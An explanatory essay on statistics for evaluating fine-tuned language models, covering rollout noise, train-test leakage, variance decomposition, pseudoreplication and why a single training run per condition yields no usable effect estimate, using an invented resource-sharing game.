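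Asking a model about a game is also an unreliable way to learn how it will play. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe might wipe out everyone's savings. Whether contributing a fair share or nothing earns more on average depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually answered correctly when asked separately which earned more, but in the game they contributed about the same amount at low risk as at high risk.

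### The case for loss

Han had serious reasons for relying on loss. Models of this size solve about 1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems. Han estimates that detecting an improvement of one percentage point would take more than 3,000 tasks per model. Full rollouts also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that writes its prompts and carries out its commands, and changing the scaffold can move the success rate by 10 percentage points or more. Measuring loss needs no scaffold, takes little compute, and uses every token. Han's main test set of 200 sessions contains about 9.4 million tokens written by the agent.

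These are good reasons to compare training datasets by loss when almost every rollout fails, but they don't show that a model with lower loss solves more problems. Han tested four checkpoints, and those with lower loss wrote first actions closer to the recorded ones. As Han acknowledges, four checkpoints would fall into a perfect order in one direction or the other by chance one time in 12. Similarity to a recorded first action is also only a proxy for solving the task. And a model trained on 1,000 random sessions had a lower loss than one trained on 500, but named the right files in 65% of its answers, compared with 68% for the other model.

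Anyone who uses the agent will run it in some scaffold, so a behaviour that appears only outside all scaffolds is of little use. The 10-point gap does rule out comparing a new model's score with one that someone else obtained in different software. If every condition runs in the same scaffold, the scaffold alone can't produce the difference between them, though it may affect the size of that difference. Repeating the comparison in a second scaffold is a reasonable way to check this.

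Take or restore has neither of Han's problems. Each rollout is 20 short choices, the scaffold is a few lines of code, and the test has to distinguish rates of 8%, 21% and 62% rather than 1% and 2%.

Loss is still useful in such a project. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) recommends using held-out error to spot broken runs and faulty data lists and, for some types of model, to decide when to stop training. It advises against using held-out error to choose between finished models, or even to decide which ones to test on the robot, because the configuration with the lowest error did worst there.

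### Leakage between training and test

Rollouts can also mislead if the test repeats the training material. Held-out loss has the same problem. *The Memory Curse* used written reasoning collected from models playing a public goods game, and many passages began almost identically. With an ordinary random split, 54% of the held-out passages would have shared their opening with a training passage, and the held-out loss would have been misleadingly low. The researchers therefore grouped passages by their first 50 characters, kept at most three per group, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the validation set. That left 1,751 passages for training and 92 for validation.

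Splitting recordings into training and test sets round by round can also leak test answers into the training data. In take or restore, the prompt for round 12 includes the moves of rounds 1 to 11, so a training example from round 12 can contain the answer to a test question about round 7 of the same episode. Each episode has to go entirely into one set, and recordings that begin from the same starting position have to go into the same set.

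Repeated testing also uses up starting positions. A team that tries ten checkpoints on the same 50 starts and keeps the best has selected for luck on those starts. It should then test that checkpoint, the base model and the control-trained model on the same 50 new starts.

### Degrees of freshness

Each row of this table describes a test that differs more from the training than the one above it, and a good result rules out another mundane explanation.

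| What is new | In take or restore | What a good result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sampling | A training prompt with a new rollout seed | One lucky episode |
| The starting stock | 150 units in a stock that holds 300 | A memorised sequence of moves |
| The wording | "Put back" in place of "restore", with the options in the other order | A reaction to particular words |
| The partners | A second agent that always takes | A habit that survives only in friendly company |
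| The game | Agents cleaning a shared house | A habit confined to one set of rules |

Sampling new responses to a training prompt is worth doing as a first check, since a model that doesn't show the behaviour even then has probably not learned it. These responses don't meet the definition of a fresh rollout, though.

Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models, without any fine-tuning, to compare the effect of rewording a game's prompt with that of replaying the game unchanged. With the original prompt, each copy of Grok 4.20 contributed 35.1 units on average, far above the fair share of 20. A rerun with the same prompt gave 35.6. One rewording that kept every rule gave 31.8, and another gave 20.6. Someone who had only repeated the original game would have concluded that contributing above the fair share was a stable trait of the model. The other four models' contributions changed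 by at most one unit under the new wording.

A rewording has to keep all the information, or it becomes a different test. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7.

Changing the partners affected most of these models more than changing the wording. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 19.9 units when it played with copies of itself, 8.5 with five scripted players that gave nothing, and 4.5 with five that gave the maximum. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which tends to contribute nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. A fine-tuned model that restores when it plays with copies of itself could depend just as much on its partners.

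In *The Memory Curse*, researchers trained an adapter only on reasoning from the public goods game, then had the merged model play three other games with 80 rounds of history in context. Cooperation rose from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each name a price and gain by undercutting each other.

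The Traveler's Dilemma is the best evidence of a general habit, because its cooperative move is labelled A3. The cooperative move was always labelled A0 in the training data and has the same label in the Trust Game, so a model that had merely learned to write "A0" would score 100% in the Trust Game but zero in the Traveler's Dilemma. The new habit was also least reliable in the Traveler's Dilemma. At three of the six history lengths, one or two of the eight runs collapsed into mutual undercutting, and with 20 rounds of history in view, average cooperation was only 74.4%.

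The model doesn't have to pass every row of the table. If the team wants a model that restores in one game with one fixed prompt, testing with new starting stocks is enough, and a failure in the shared house would not count against the training. To claim that the model now looks after shared resources, the team would need to test far more than new starting stocks.

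## Where randomness enters, and what counts as an independent result

The checkpoint trained on restoring scored 62%, and chance affected that number at every step between the training data and the final count. A team can find out how much variation a step adds by repeating it. Repeating only the last steps, which take the least compute, leaves the random outcomes of the earlier steps unchanged.

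### From the training data to the score

| Step | What chance decides | How to see its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the training data | Which examples the demonstrator happens to produce | Generate a new dataset and train on it |
| Training | The adapter's starting values and the order of the examples | Train again with a new training seed |
| Starting an episode | The opening stock, the partners | Start rollouts from other positions |
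| Playing an episode | Which tokens the software samples | Replay with a new rollout seed |
| Computing | Tiny rounding differences | Rerun, on other machines too |
| Scoring | The judge's verdicts | Rescore with other judges |

The first row is easy to forget. If a stronger model wrote the examples of restoring at a temperature above zero, running the same prompts again would have produced different examples. Five training runs on one dataset all share its quirks, so they only show what that dataset does to the base model. The team would have to generate more datasets to learn what examples of restoring do in general.

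The base model also depends on chance, through its initial weights and the order of its training data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT from scratch 25 times, varying both, so that researchers could check whether a finding about BERT held for more than one copy. Few teams could afford to do this with a current model. Most fine-tune one copy of one base model, and their conclusions apply to that copy.

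Computers add numbers with limited precision, so rounding makes the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Software that runs a model for many users processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. If "take" and "restore" have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which word the model picks, even at temperature 0.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths questions, one model's score differed by up to 8 points between clusters. Part of this difference is probably sampling noise, since scores from five identical clusters would typically span about 4 points if each averaged ten runs, as the study's AIME scores generally do. Still, a team should not test one condition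 on one cluster and the other on another.

In take or restore, a program reads the moves, so scoring adds no randomness. A language model used as a judge can add more than all the other steps. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 two-part questions and then score all the answers out of 10. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but the two tied when Qwen was. More questions would not have resolved the disagreement, because each judge's bias is consistent. Averaging over several judges reduces the bias but can't remove any that they all share.

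Using one judge for both conditions cancels any bias that raises or lowers all scores equally, but not a preference for one model's style. Getting the same scores when the judge is asked again doesn't rule out such a preference. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, explains that agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one judge model supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model.

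### "One seed per condition"

Researchers who train once per condition and then run many rollouts may know precisely how each checkpoint behaves, but they don't know how a checkpoint from another training seed would behave.

In the other, they played one rollout per checkpoint. For take or restore that means 20 choices, and the same weights might behave quite differently in the next game. If the researchers also trained only once, they know little about the checkpoint and less about the recipe. If they trained thirty times, they still know little about any one checkpoint but a fair amount about the recipe's average behaviour.

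### The same weights, tested again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies when only the rollouts change. They tested three models in two scaffolds, at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developers recommend. Each of these 12 configurations attempted the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Someone who tested each of two models once could therefore see a 3-point improvement where none existed.

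The widest range came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 solved between 60.6% and 66.6% of the problems. In two rollouts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning and then diverged. In one, it planned to search for a piece of code, then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, then searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

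Ranges of this size are about what chance should produce. If a model had an independent 31% chance of solving each of 500 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. The fine-tuned model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. This is lower because there are many problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

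Large differences can easily exceed this noise. DeepSWE-preview is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B. In the scaffold used to train it, DeepSWE-preview scored between 31.6% and 37.0% and Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, each at its own recommended temperature. These ranges don't overlap. At temperature 0, however, the base model did better, averaging 22.3% to the fine-tuned model's 19.2%. With ten runs each, that gap is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Whether the fine-tuned model beats its base therefore depends on the temperature, which has to be included in any claim about either model's performance.

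Lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier would also be a mistake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The team would also be testing a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

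Hochlehnert and colleagues used repeated testing to check published claims about training. Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve one small model's maths. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert's team retested the published checkpoints with the same software and hardware, running each checkpoint ten times on the small tests.

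| Checkpoint | AIME'24, average of ten runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

None of the OpenRS gains was statistically significant on retesting. Chance in sampling may not fully explain this result, because the original OpenRS scores already averaged 32 answers per question. The study also found that changing only the temperature setting could move a model's accuracy by up to 15 points.

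Some gains held up. DeepScaleR led by 8.3 points, about three standard errors, and by 8.0 points on the following year's questions. Fine-tuning on written reasoning also gave consistent improvements. On MATH500, a larger test, OpenThinker scored 88.3%, compared with 77.1% for the model it was fine-tuned from.

All of these comparisons are between particular checkpoints. Hochlehnert and colleagues retrained none of the models, so they can't tell how often DeepScaleR's recipe would produce such a gain, or whether another run of the OpenRS recipe would produce one.

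### Splitting the variance

Separating the randomness of training from the randomness of testing requires repeating both. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this with very small networks in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world where an agent sees only the few squares in front of it. The agent had 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca used reinforcement learning to train 30 LSTMs, which can carry information from step to step, and 30 MLPs, which have no memory, then replayed each trained network three times on the same 64 test maps.

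In the model for these results, the outcome for training seed *s* on map *m* in replay *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it breaks down as

y(s, m, r) = μ + a(s) + b(m) + c(s, m) + e(s, m, r)

Here μ is the overall average, and a(s) is how much better or worse than average the network from seed *s* does. Some maps are harder for every network, which b(m) captures, and c(s, m) allows for a network that finds a particular map easier or harder than the other networks do. The last term, e(s, m, r), is the luck of one replay. Each of the four has its own variance. If a condition has S training runs, each playing M maps R times, the variance of its average score is

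σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × map)/(S·M) + σ²(noise)/(S·M·R) + σ²(map)/M

More replays increase R, which shrinks only the noise term. More maps increase M, which shrinks every term except the first, σ²(seed)/S. Only more training runs shrink that term. The map term matters for claims about maps outside the test. It cancels out when two conditions play the same 64 maps and the claim concerns only those maps.

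The four variances for the memory-free network were as follows. The last column applies to a single training run that plays each of the 64 maps once.

| Source | Variance of one outcome | Contribution to one run's average |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0.0014, or nothing if the maps are fixed |

The training seed contributes by far the least variance to a single outcome but the most to the average over 64 maps, because averaging divides the variance from the other three sources by 64 and does not reduce the variance from the seed.

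On a fixed set of maps, the average score of one training run has a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Replaying each map ten times reduces this to 6.1, and unlimited replays would reduce it to 5.9. With unlimited maps as well, 5.7 points would remain because of the training seed. Even with 30 training runs, this last figure is a rough estimate, and the study's 95% interval for the seed variance corresponds to standard deviations from 3.5 to 7.3 points. These figures come from tiny networks on one task. A fine-tuned language model will have different ones, but its variance can be divided by source in the same way.

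The share of variation that comes from testing also depends on the score. When Reveron-Fonseca compared runs by their success rates in one round of testing, testing noise accounted for 37% of the variance between memory-free networks, 16% between LSTMs, and 25% in the gap between the two. But it accounted for 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an LSTM had "acquired" the task. Replaying the same saved weights changed this verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. A team that sorts its checkpoints into "learned to restore" and "didn't" can expect similar changes in verdict close to the threshold.

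In take or restore, starting positions correspond to maps, and repeating the same ones helps only up to a limit. Miller calculates that, for a yes-or-no test with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repeats cut it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be on the test. A team that wants to generalise to new starting positions should add positions instead of replaying the old ones.

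Repeated training does not explain an effect, either. The LSTM beat the memory-free network by 25 points on average and did at least as well on all 30 seeds. That advantage was real, but most of it came from knowing how much time had passed. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a larger memory-free network the number of elapsed steps as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps.

### Leaf bags and checkpoints

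The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must repeat independently to test a given claim. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, explains it with bags of maple leaves. Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre than at 10, and sinks eight bags at a single spot at each depth. A statistical test on the 16 bags may find a clear difference between the two spots, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To test the effect of depth, the ecologist has to spread the bags over several spots at each depth, because the spots are the units of replication.

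Hurlbert calls it pseudoreplication when a researcher tests a treatment's effect using repeated measurements that are not independent repeats of the treatment. He found it in 27% of 176 field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

Rollouts from one checkpoint are repeated samples from a single training run. Fifty rollouts from each of two checkpoints can show that the checkpoints differ, but not that they differ more than two checkpoints trained on the same data with different seeds would.

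Wherever computers make measurements easy to collect, people make the same mistake of counting them as independent results. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against treating 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants. Successive steps of one training run aren't independent either. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which reports one training run per condition, notes that the steps are correlated and describes its comparisons instead of testing them formally.

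Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, complain that the concept of pseudoreplication became a doctrine for accepting or rejecting papers and received very little critical analysis. Hurlbert's own position is less rigid. He located the error in combining a design with an unsuitable test, and later pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments still allow valid tests of an effect. Training one model per condition is therefore not an error in itself, but using the spread between rollouts to judge an effect of training is.

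### How many choices are 1,000 choices worth?

Even for a claim about one checkpoint, the 1,000 choices in the invented game are not 1,000 independent results. The model makes each choice with its earlier ones in view, so a rollout that begins with restoring tends to continue that way. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their correction, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, also discusses, is the design effect:

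design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of choices in a rollout and ρ is the correlation between two choices from the same rollout. If ρ is 0.4 and each rollout has 20 choices, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so 1,000 choices give as much information as 1,000/8.6, or about 116, independent ones. That number would be 1,000 if ρ were 0, and 50 if ρ were 1, since each rollout would then consist entirely of taking or entirely of restoring.

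Longer games add little independent evidence. With 100 rounds per rollout and the same ρ, the team would have 5,000 choices, worth about 123 independent ones. Running 250 rollouts of the original length would also give 5,000 choices, but these would be worth about 581 independent ones.

The correction leaves the 62% as it is and widens the interval around it. Treating all 1,000 choices as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval from 59% to 65%. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 8.6 gives 4.5 points and an interval from 53% to 71%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the mistake is hard to spot because the estimate is the same either way. The researchers group every answer to a prompt, and to paraphrases of that prompt, into one cluster. In one of their measurements, counting rows instead of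 clusters would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

The team can calculate the standard error without knowing ρ. It can do this by finding the share of restoring in each rollout, then dividing the standard deviation of the 50 shares (about 32 points here) by the square root of 50, which gives the same 4.5 points. Krishnamachari also recommends reducing each independent run to one number before doing any statistics.

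When clusters differ in size, Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of scores and s̄ is their average. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores within the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The questions therefore gave about as much precision as one-ninth as many independent questions would have.

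This formula needs plenty of clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%. The invented game's 50 rollouts are just enough if each starts from a different position. If the team played five rollouts from each of ten positions and wants to generalise to new positions, it has only ten clusters.

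### Two claims, stated exactly

Fix the game, the range of starting positions, the temperature and the scaffold. Let q(c) be the share of choices in which checkpoint *c* would restore over an unlimited number of fresh rollouts. A claim about one model compares two particular checkpoints:

q(the restoring checkpoint) > q(the control checkpoint)

The team can settle this with rollouts alone. The measured gap is 41 points, with a 95% interval of about 29 to 53 after correcting for clustering (ρ = 0.4 for both checkpoints). With 500 rollouts per checkpoint, the interval would shrink to about 37 to 45, and more rollouts would keep narrowing it.

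A claim about the training concerns an average over the checkpoints that a recipe could have produced. Sellam and colleagues draw this line between an artifact, meaning the particular model that someone tested, and the procedure that created it. They summarise a procedure by its average result over all seeds. In the invented game, let θ(condition) be the average of q(c) over all training seeds for that condition. The effect is then

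δ = θ(restoring) − θ(control)

and the claim is that δ is greater than zero. The gap of 41 points is one draw from the gaps that different pairs of training runs would give, and more rollouts only measure that one draw more accurately.

A positive δ doesn't guarantee that every run works. If half the restoring runs produced models that restore 100% of the time and the other half produced models that do so 24% of the time, θ(restoring) would be 62%. A team that plans to train only once would want to know the split as well as the average.

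### A company that will deploy one checkpoint

Suppose a company plans to deploy only the 62% checkpoint. Its engineers argue that training seeds are irrelevant because customers will never use the models that other seeds would have produced.

They are right about the decision to deploy. Customers will use one set of weights in many episodes, and fresh rollouts are a sample of such episodes as long as the temperature, partners and starting positions match those in real use. The company can decide whether to switch by comparing this checkpoint with the model now in service. A second training run would add little to that decision, because it would produce different weights that the company doesn't intend to deploy.

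The engineers can also attribute the rise from the base model's 8% to the training run, since the adapter from that run is the only difference between the two models. It is harder to say whether the *examples of restoring* made the difference, because the control-trained model's 21% also comes from a single run, and a lucky seed in one condition or an unlucky one in the other could account for part of the 41-point gap. This uncertainty matters if the company is about to pay for ten times as many examples.

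Most companies also replace their models. When a new base model arrives, the old adapter no longer fits, so the company has to run the training recipe again. Rollouts from the old checkpoint are not evidence of how the new one behaves. The company can test each new checkpoint before release and reject the bad ones, which would keep its customers safe even if it knew nothing about how reliable the recipe is. But unless it knows how often the recipe produces a bad checkpoint, it can't tell whether to budget for one training run per release or six.

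## Why one training run per condition gives no interval and no usable effect estimate

The team in the invented example wants to know δ, the average effect of training on examples of restoring. It has only one restoring checkpoint, at 62%, and one control checkpoint, at 21%. From these two training runs, the team cannot estimate how far the 41-point gap is likely to be from δ.

### One equation, three unknowns

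Each training run's result is the average for its condition plus a deviation that belongs to that run alone. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, start from the same model. For the team's two runs it gives

62 = θ(restoring) + a

21 = θ(control) + b

Here *a* is how much more this checkpoint restores than the average checkpoint from its recipe, and *b* is the same for the control checkpoint. (Both also include a little luck from the 50 rollouts.) Subtracting gives

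41 = δ + a − b

The team knows only the left-hand side of the equation. An effect of 41 points with no deviations fits, but so does an effect of zero with a = 30 and b = −11, or an effect of 60 with a = −15 and b = 4. The team can't call any of these unlikely without knowing how large the deviations usually are.

The usual way to find out is to calculate the sample variance of several runs:

s² = Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1)

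The x_i are the results of *n* runs from one condition and x̄ is their average. The formula divides by n − 1, which Krishnamachari gives as the standard correction for bias, because x̄ comes from the same results and so lies a little too close to them. If two runs scored 62 and 19, x̄ would be 40.5, s² would be 924.5 and the standard deviation about 30 points. With one run, x̄ equals that run's result, so the sum and n − 1 are both zero and s² is undefined. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare retraining with a new seed to calibrating an instrument by measuring the same object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length.

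The spread of a single run is undefined, but a table of results can show it as zero. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained most of their models three times, but in one setting two of the three runs ran out of memory. Their table gives the remaining run's score as 0.020 ± 0.000, with a footnote explaining that this is the standard error of one value. Elsewhere in the same table, 0.000 ± 0.000 summarises three runs that all scored zero. Without the footnote, readers could not tell that the first ± 0.000 came from one run and the second from three.

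The team can't use the spread between its two runs, 62 and 21, as a measure of noise, because that spread includes the effect it is trying to measure. Treating all of it as noise assumes that δ is zero. A formula that allows the two conditions to have different averages divides by the number of runs minus two, which is again zero.

### What an interval over rollouts measures

The interval of 29 to 53 points that the team calculated from its rollouts isn't a valid interval for δ, because every rollout from the restoring checkpoint includes the same *a*. If one rollout scores θ + *a* + e₁ and another scores θ + *a* + e₂, their difference is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't depend on *a*. Any error bar calculated from differences between rollouts is therefore the same whether *a* is 1 point or 40.

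Deshmukh and colleagues measured how much scores varied between training runs and between repeated samples from one model. Their method edits a model's failed answers into correct ones and trains on the result. Three runs on maths problems, differing only in the training seed, scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same test. Sampling new answers from a single checkpoint typically moved the score by about 0.006 on their larger tests, and they estimated that the variation between runs was roughly fifty times as large. If they had trained only the first model and reported 0.749 ± 0.006, the error bar would have been correct for that model, but the other two models' scores would have fallen far outside it.

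The gap between the two kinds of error is often smaller than this. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's tests of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions implied an error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was about twice as large. Working out either ratio, fifty or two, requires more than one training run.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, shows where the missing piece belongs. The researchers trained with three seeds per condition and calculated the standard error of each average as

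SE² = V + s²/3

V is the uncertainty from testing on one particular group of people, estimated by resampling those people 2,000 times. The term s²/3 is the uncertainty from the training seeds, and a difference between two conditions includes one such term for each condition. A team with one run per condition can calculate V but not s², so reporting V alone sets the seed terms to zero, which assumes that retraining never changes the result.

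*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, defends using a single seed in some cases. Its example is a technique in which a fast model drafts text for a slower one to accept or reject. The average length of the accepted drafts varied so little between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.082) that one trial seemed enough. One trial can describe the system that was tested, but a small spread between prompts, like a small spread between rollouts, doesn't show how much the results would change with retraining. The same chapter rejects the use of a single seed to support claims of gains from training, such as a 2-point improvement in accuracy from reinforcement learning, because variation between seeds dominates.

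### Ten training runs

Suppose the team now trains four more models in each condition. All ten runs use different training seeds, so the order of the results within a row has no meaning.

| Training data | Share of choices to restore, by run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | 62%, 19%, 58%, 24%, 66% | 45.8% | 22.4 points |
| Control | 21%, 15%, 34%, 18%, 27% | 23.0% | 7.6 points |

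The estimated effect is 45.8 − 23.0 = 22.8 points, little more than half of the 41-point difference between the original two runs. The other 18.2 points arose because the original restoring checkpoint was 16.2 points above its condition's average and the original control was 2 points below its own.

The team can now calculate an interval. Because the two conditions have very different spreads, it uses Welch's method, which doesn't assume that they are equal. For the restoring runs, the squared distances from the average add up to 2,012.8, so s² = 2,012.8/4 = 503.2. For the control runs, s² = 230/4 = 57.5. The standard error of the difference is

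SE = √(503.2/5 + 57.5/5) = √(100.64 + 11.5) = 10.6 points

The degrees of freedom, which measure how much information there is about the spread, come to

ν = (100.64 + 11.5)² / (100.64²/4 + 11.5²/4) = 4.9

With 4.9 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.59 standard errors either way, or 27.4 points. It runs from about −5 to 50. (With plentiful data the multiplier would be 1.96, and the larger figure allows for the uncertainty in the spread itself.)

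So even with eight more training runs, ten in total, we can't tell whether the examples of restoring had any average effect. The original interval from 29 to 53 looked more conclusive because it covered only the difference between the two original models, not the average effect across training runs. The new estimate of 22.8 lies outside that interval, and more rollouts from those two models would only have narrowed it around 41.

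More rollouts would do little to narrow the new interval either. The ten results already include rollout noise, so s² needs no extra term for it, as Knopov and Shvai prove for runs that each have their own test sample. Assuming the same correlation between choices as before, rollout noise accounts for only about 18 of the 503.2 in the restoring runs' variance. Even with unlimited rollouts from all ten checkpoints, the team would still expect an interval from about −4 to 50.

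The restoring runs in the table also fall into two groups, which a single run could not have shown. Three lie between 58% and 66%, and two lie between 19% and 24%. Perhaps the training either works or doesn't, in which case the average of 45.8% doesn't describe any of the models. Five runs are too few to be sure of this. They are also too few to check Welch's assumption that results follow roughly a bell curve around the average, so the limits of the interval are approximate.

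### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve. If the examples of restoring made no difference, every way of assigning the labels "restoring" and "control" to the finished runs was equally likely. The test calculates the gap for each possible assignment, and the p-value is the share of assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

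With one run per condition, a permutation test has only two ways to assign the condition labels to the runs. One gives a gap of 41 points and the other a gap of −41. Both are as large in absolute value as the observed gap, so the two-sided p-value is 1. It would also be 1 if the checkpoints had scored 100% and 0%.

With more runs, the most convincing result possible is that every restoring run beats every control run. Only the real assignment of runs to conditions and its mirror image are then that extreme, which sets a lower limit on the p-value.

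| Runs per condition | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The number of rollouts doesn't appear in this table. A team with fewer than four runs per condition can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, whatever the results. A t-test can give a lower p-value with two or three runs, but only by assuming the results follow a bell curve, which the team can't check with so few runs.

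In the invented example, 24 of the 252 assignments give a gap of 22.8 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.095. This agrees with the Welch interval, which narrowly includes zero.

The two conditions need not have the same number of runs. With one restoring run and 19 control runs, there are 20 possible assignments, so if the restoring run differs more from the rest than any other run does, the p-value is 0.05. This would be evidence that the restoring data changed something, but it would not show how much a second restoring run might differ from the first.

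### Unbiased and still unusable

The 41-point difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect, because the deviations *a* and *b* each average to zero over all training seeds by definition. But the team has only one such difference, and it could be far from the average.

With one run per condition, the team could have got any of the five restoring runs and any of the five control runs, which makes 25 possible pairs. The gaps between them average exactly 22.8 points, as an unbiased estimate should, but they range from −15 to 51. Only one is within 5 points of the average, and five are negative. A team with the restoring run at 19% and the control run at 15% would have seen a gap of 4 points and might have abandoned the method.

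For the estimate to be unbiased, teams must also report it whatever its size. If they write up only gaps of more than 20 points, 15 of the 25 pairs qualify, and their average gap is 39 points. The published average would then overstate the effect by 70%, even if every team had measured its own checkpoints perfectly.

A difference between single training runs is hard to use even when nobody has selected it. A company comparing this method with a cheaper one that gained 30 points has no basis for preferring either. Someone combining several studies normally gives more weight to the more precise ones, but can't do this for a difference whose precision is unknown.

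Using the same training seed in both conditions may make *a* and *b* move together, so that part of the deviation cancels. But the team then has only one paired difference, which still gives no interval because its sample variance is also zero divided by zero.

### When the comparison is with the base model

The untouched base model, which restores in 8% of its choices, is one fixed checkpoint, so for this comparison it has no training seed to vary. The equation for the original restoring run becomes

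62 − 8 = (θ(restoring) − 8) + a

The deviation *b* is gone, but *a* remains, and one run isn't enough to estimate how large *a* tends to be. In the invented example, *a* is by far the larger of the two because the restoring runs vary about three times as much as the control runs.

With all five restoring runs, the average rise in this comparison is 37.8 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 66. This is a clearer result than the comparison with the control gives. On these assumptions, the team can conclude that fine-tuning on this data raises restoring on average. But the average control run also rises by 15 points, even though its training data contains no examples of restoring.

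### Intervals from a single observation

Strictly speaking, one observation can give a confidence interval. Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, calls the belief that this is impossible statistical folklore and shows that it is wrong. Portnoy and DasGupta (2022), in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, trace the first published version to Abbott and Rosenblatt in 1962. Wall, Boen and Tweedie refined the idea in *An Effective Confidence Interval for the Mean With Samples of Size One and Two* (2001).

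Suppose X is a single draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose average and standard deviation are both unknown. The interval

X ± 9.68 |X|

then contains the true average at least 95% of the time. It misses only if X happens to land close to zero while the true average is much further away. If the standard deviation is small, X lands near the true average instead. If it is large, X is seldom close to zero. The danger is greatest in between, when the true average is about one standard deviation from zero.

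Rodríguez's formula confirms the multiplier. For a multiplier *t*, the greatest possible chance of a miss is

Φ((t + 1)k) − Φ((t − 1)k), where k = √(ln((t + 1)/(t − 1)) / 2t)

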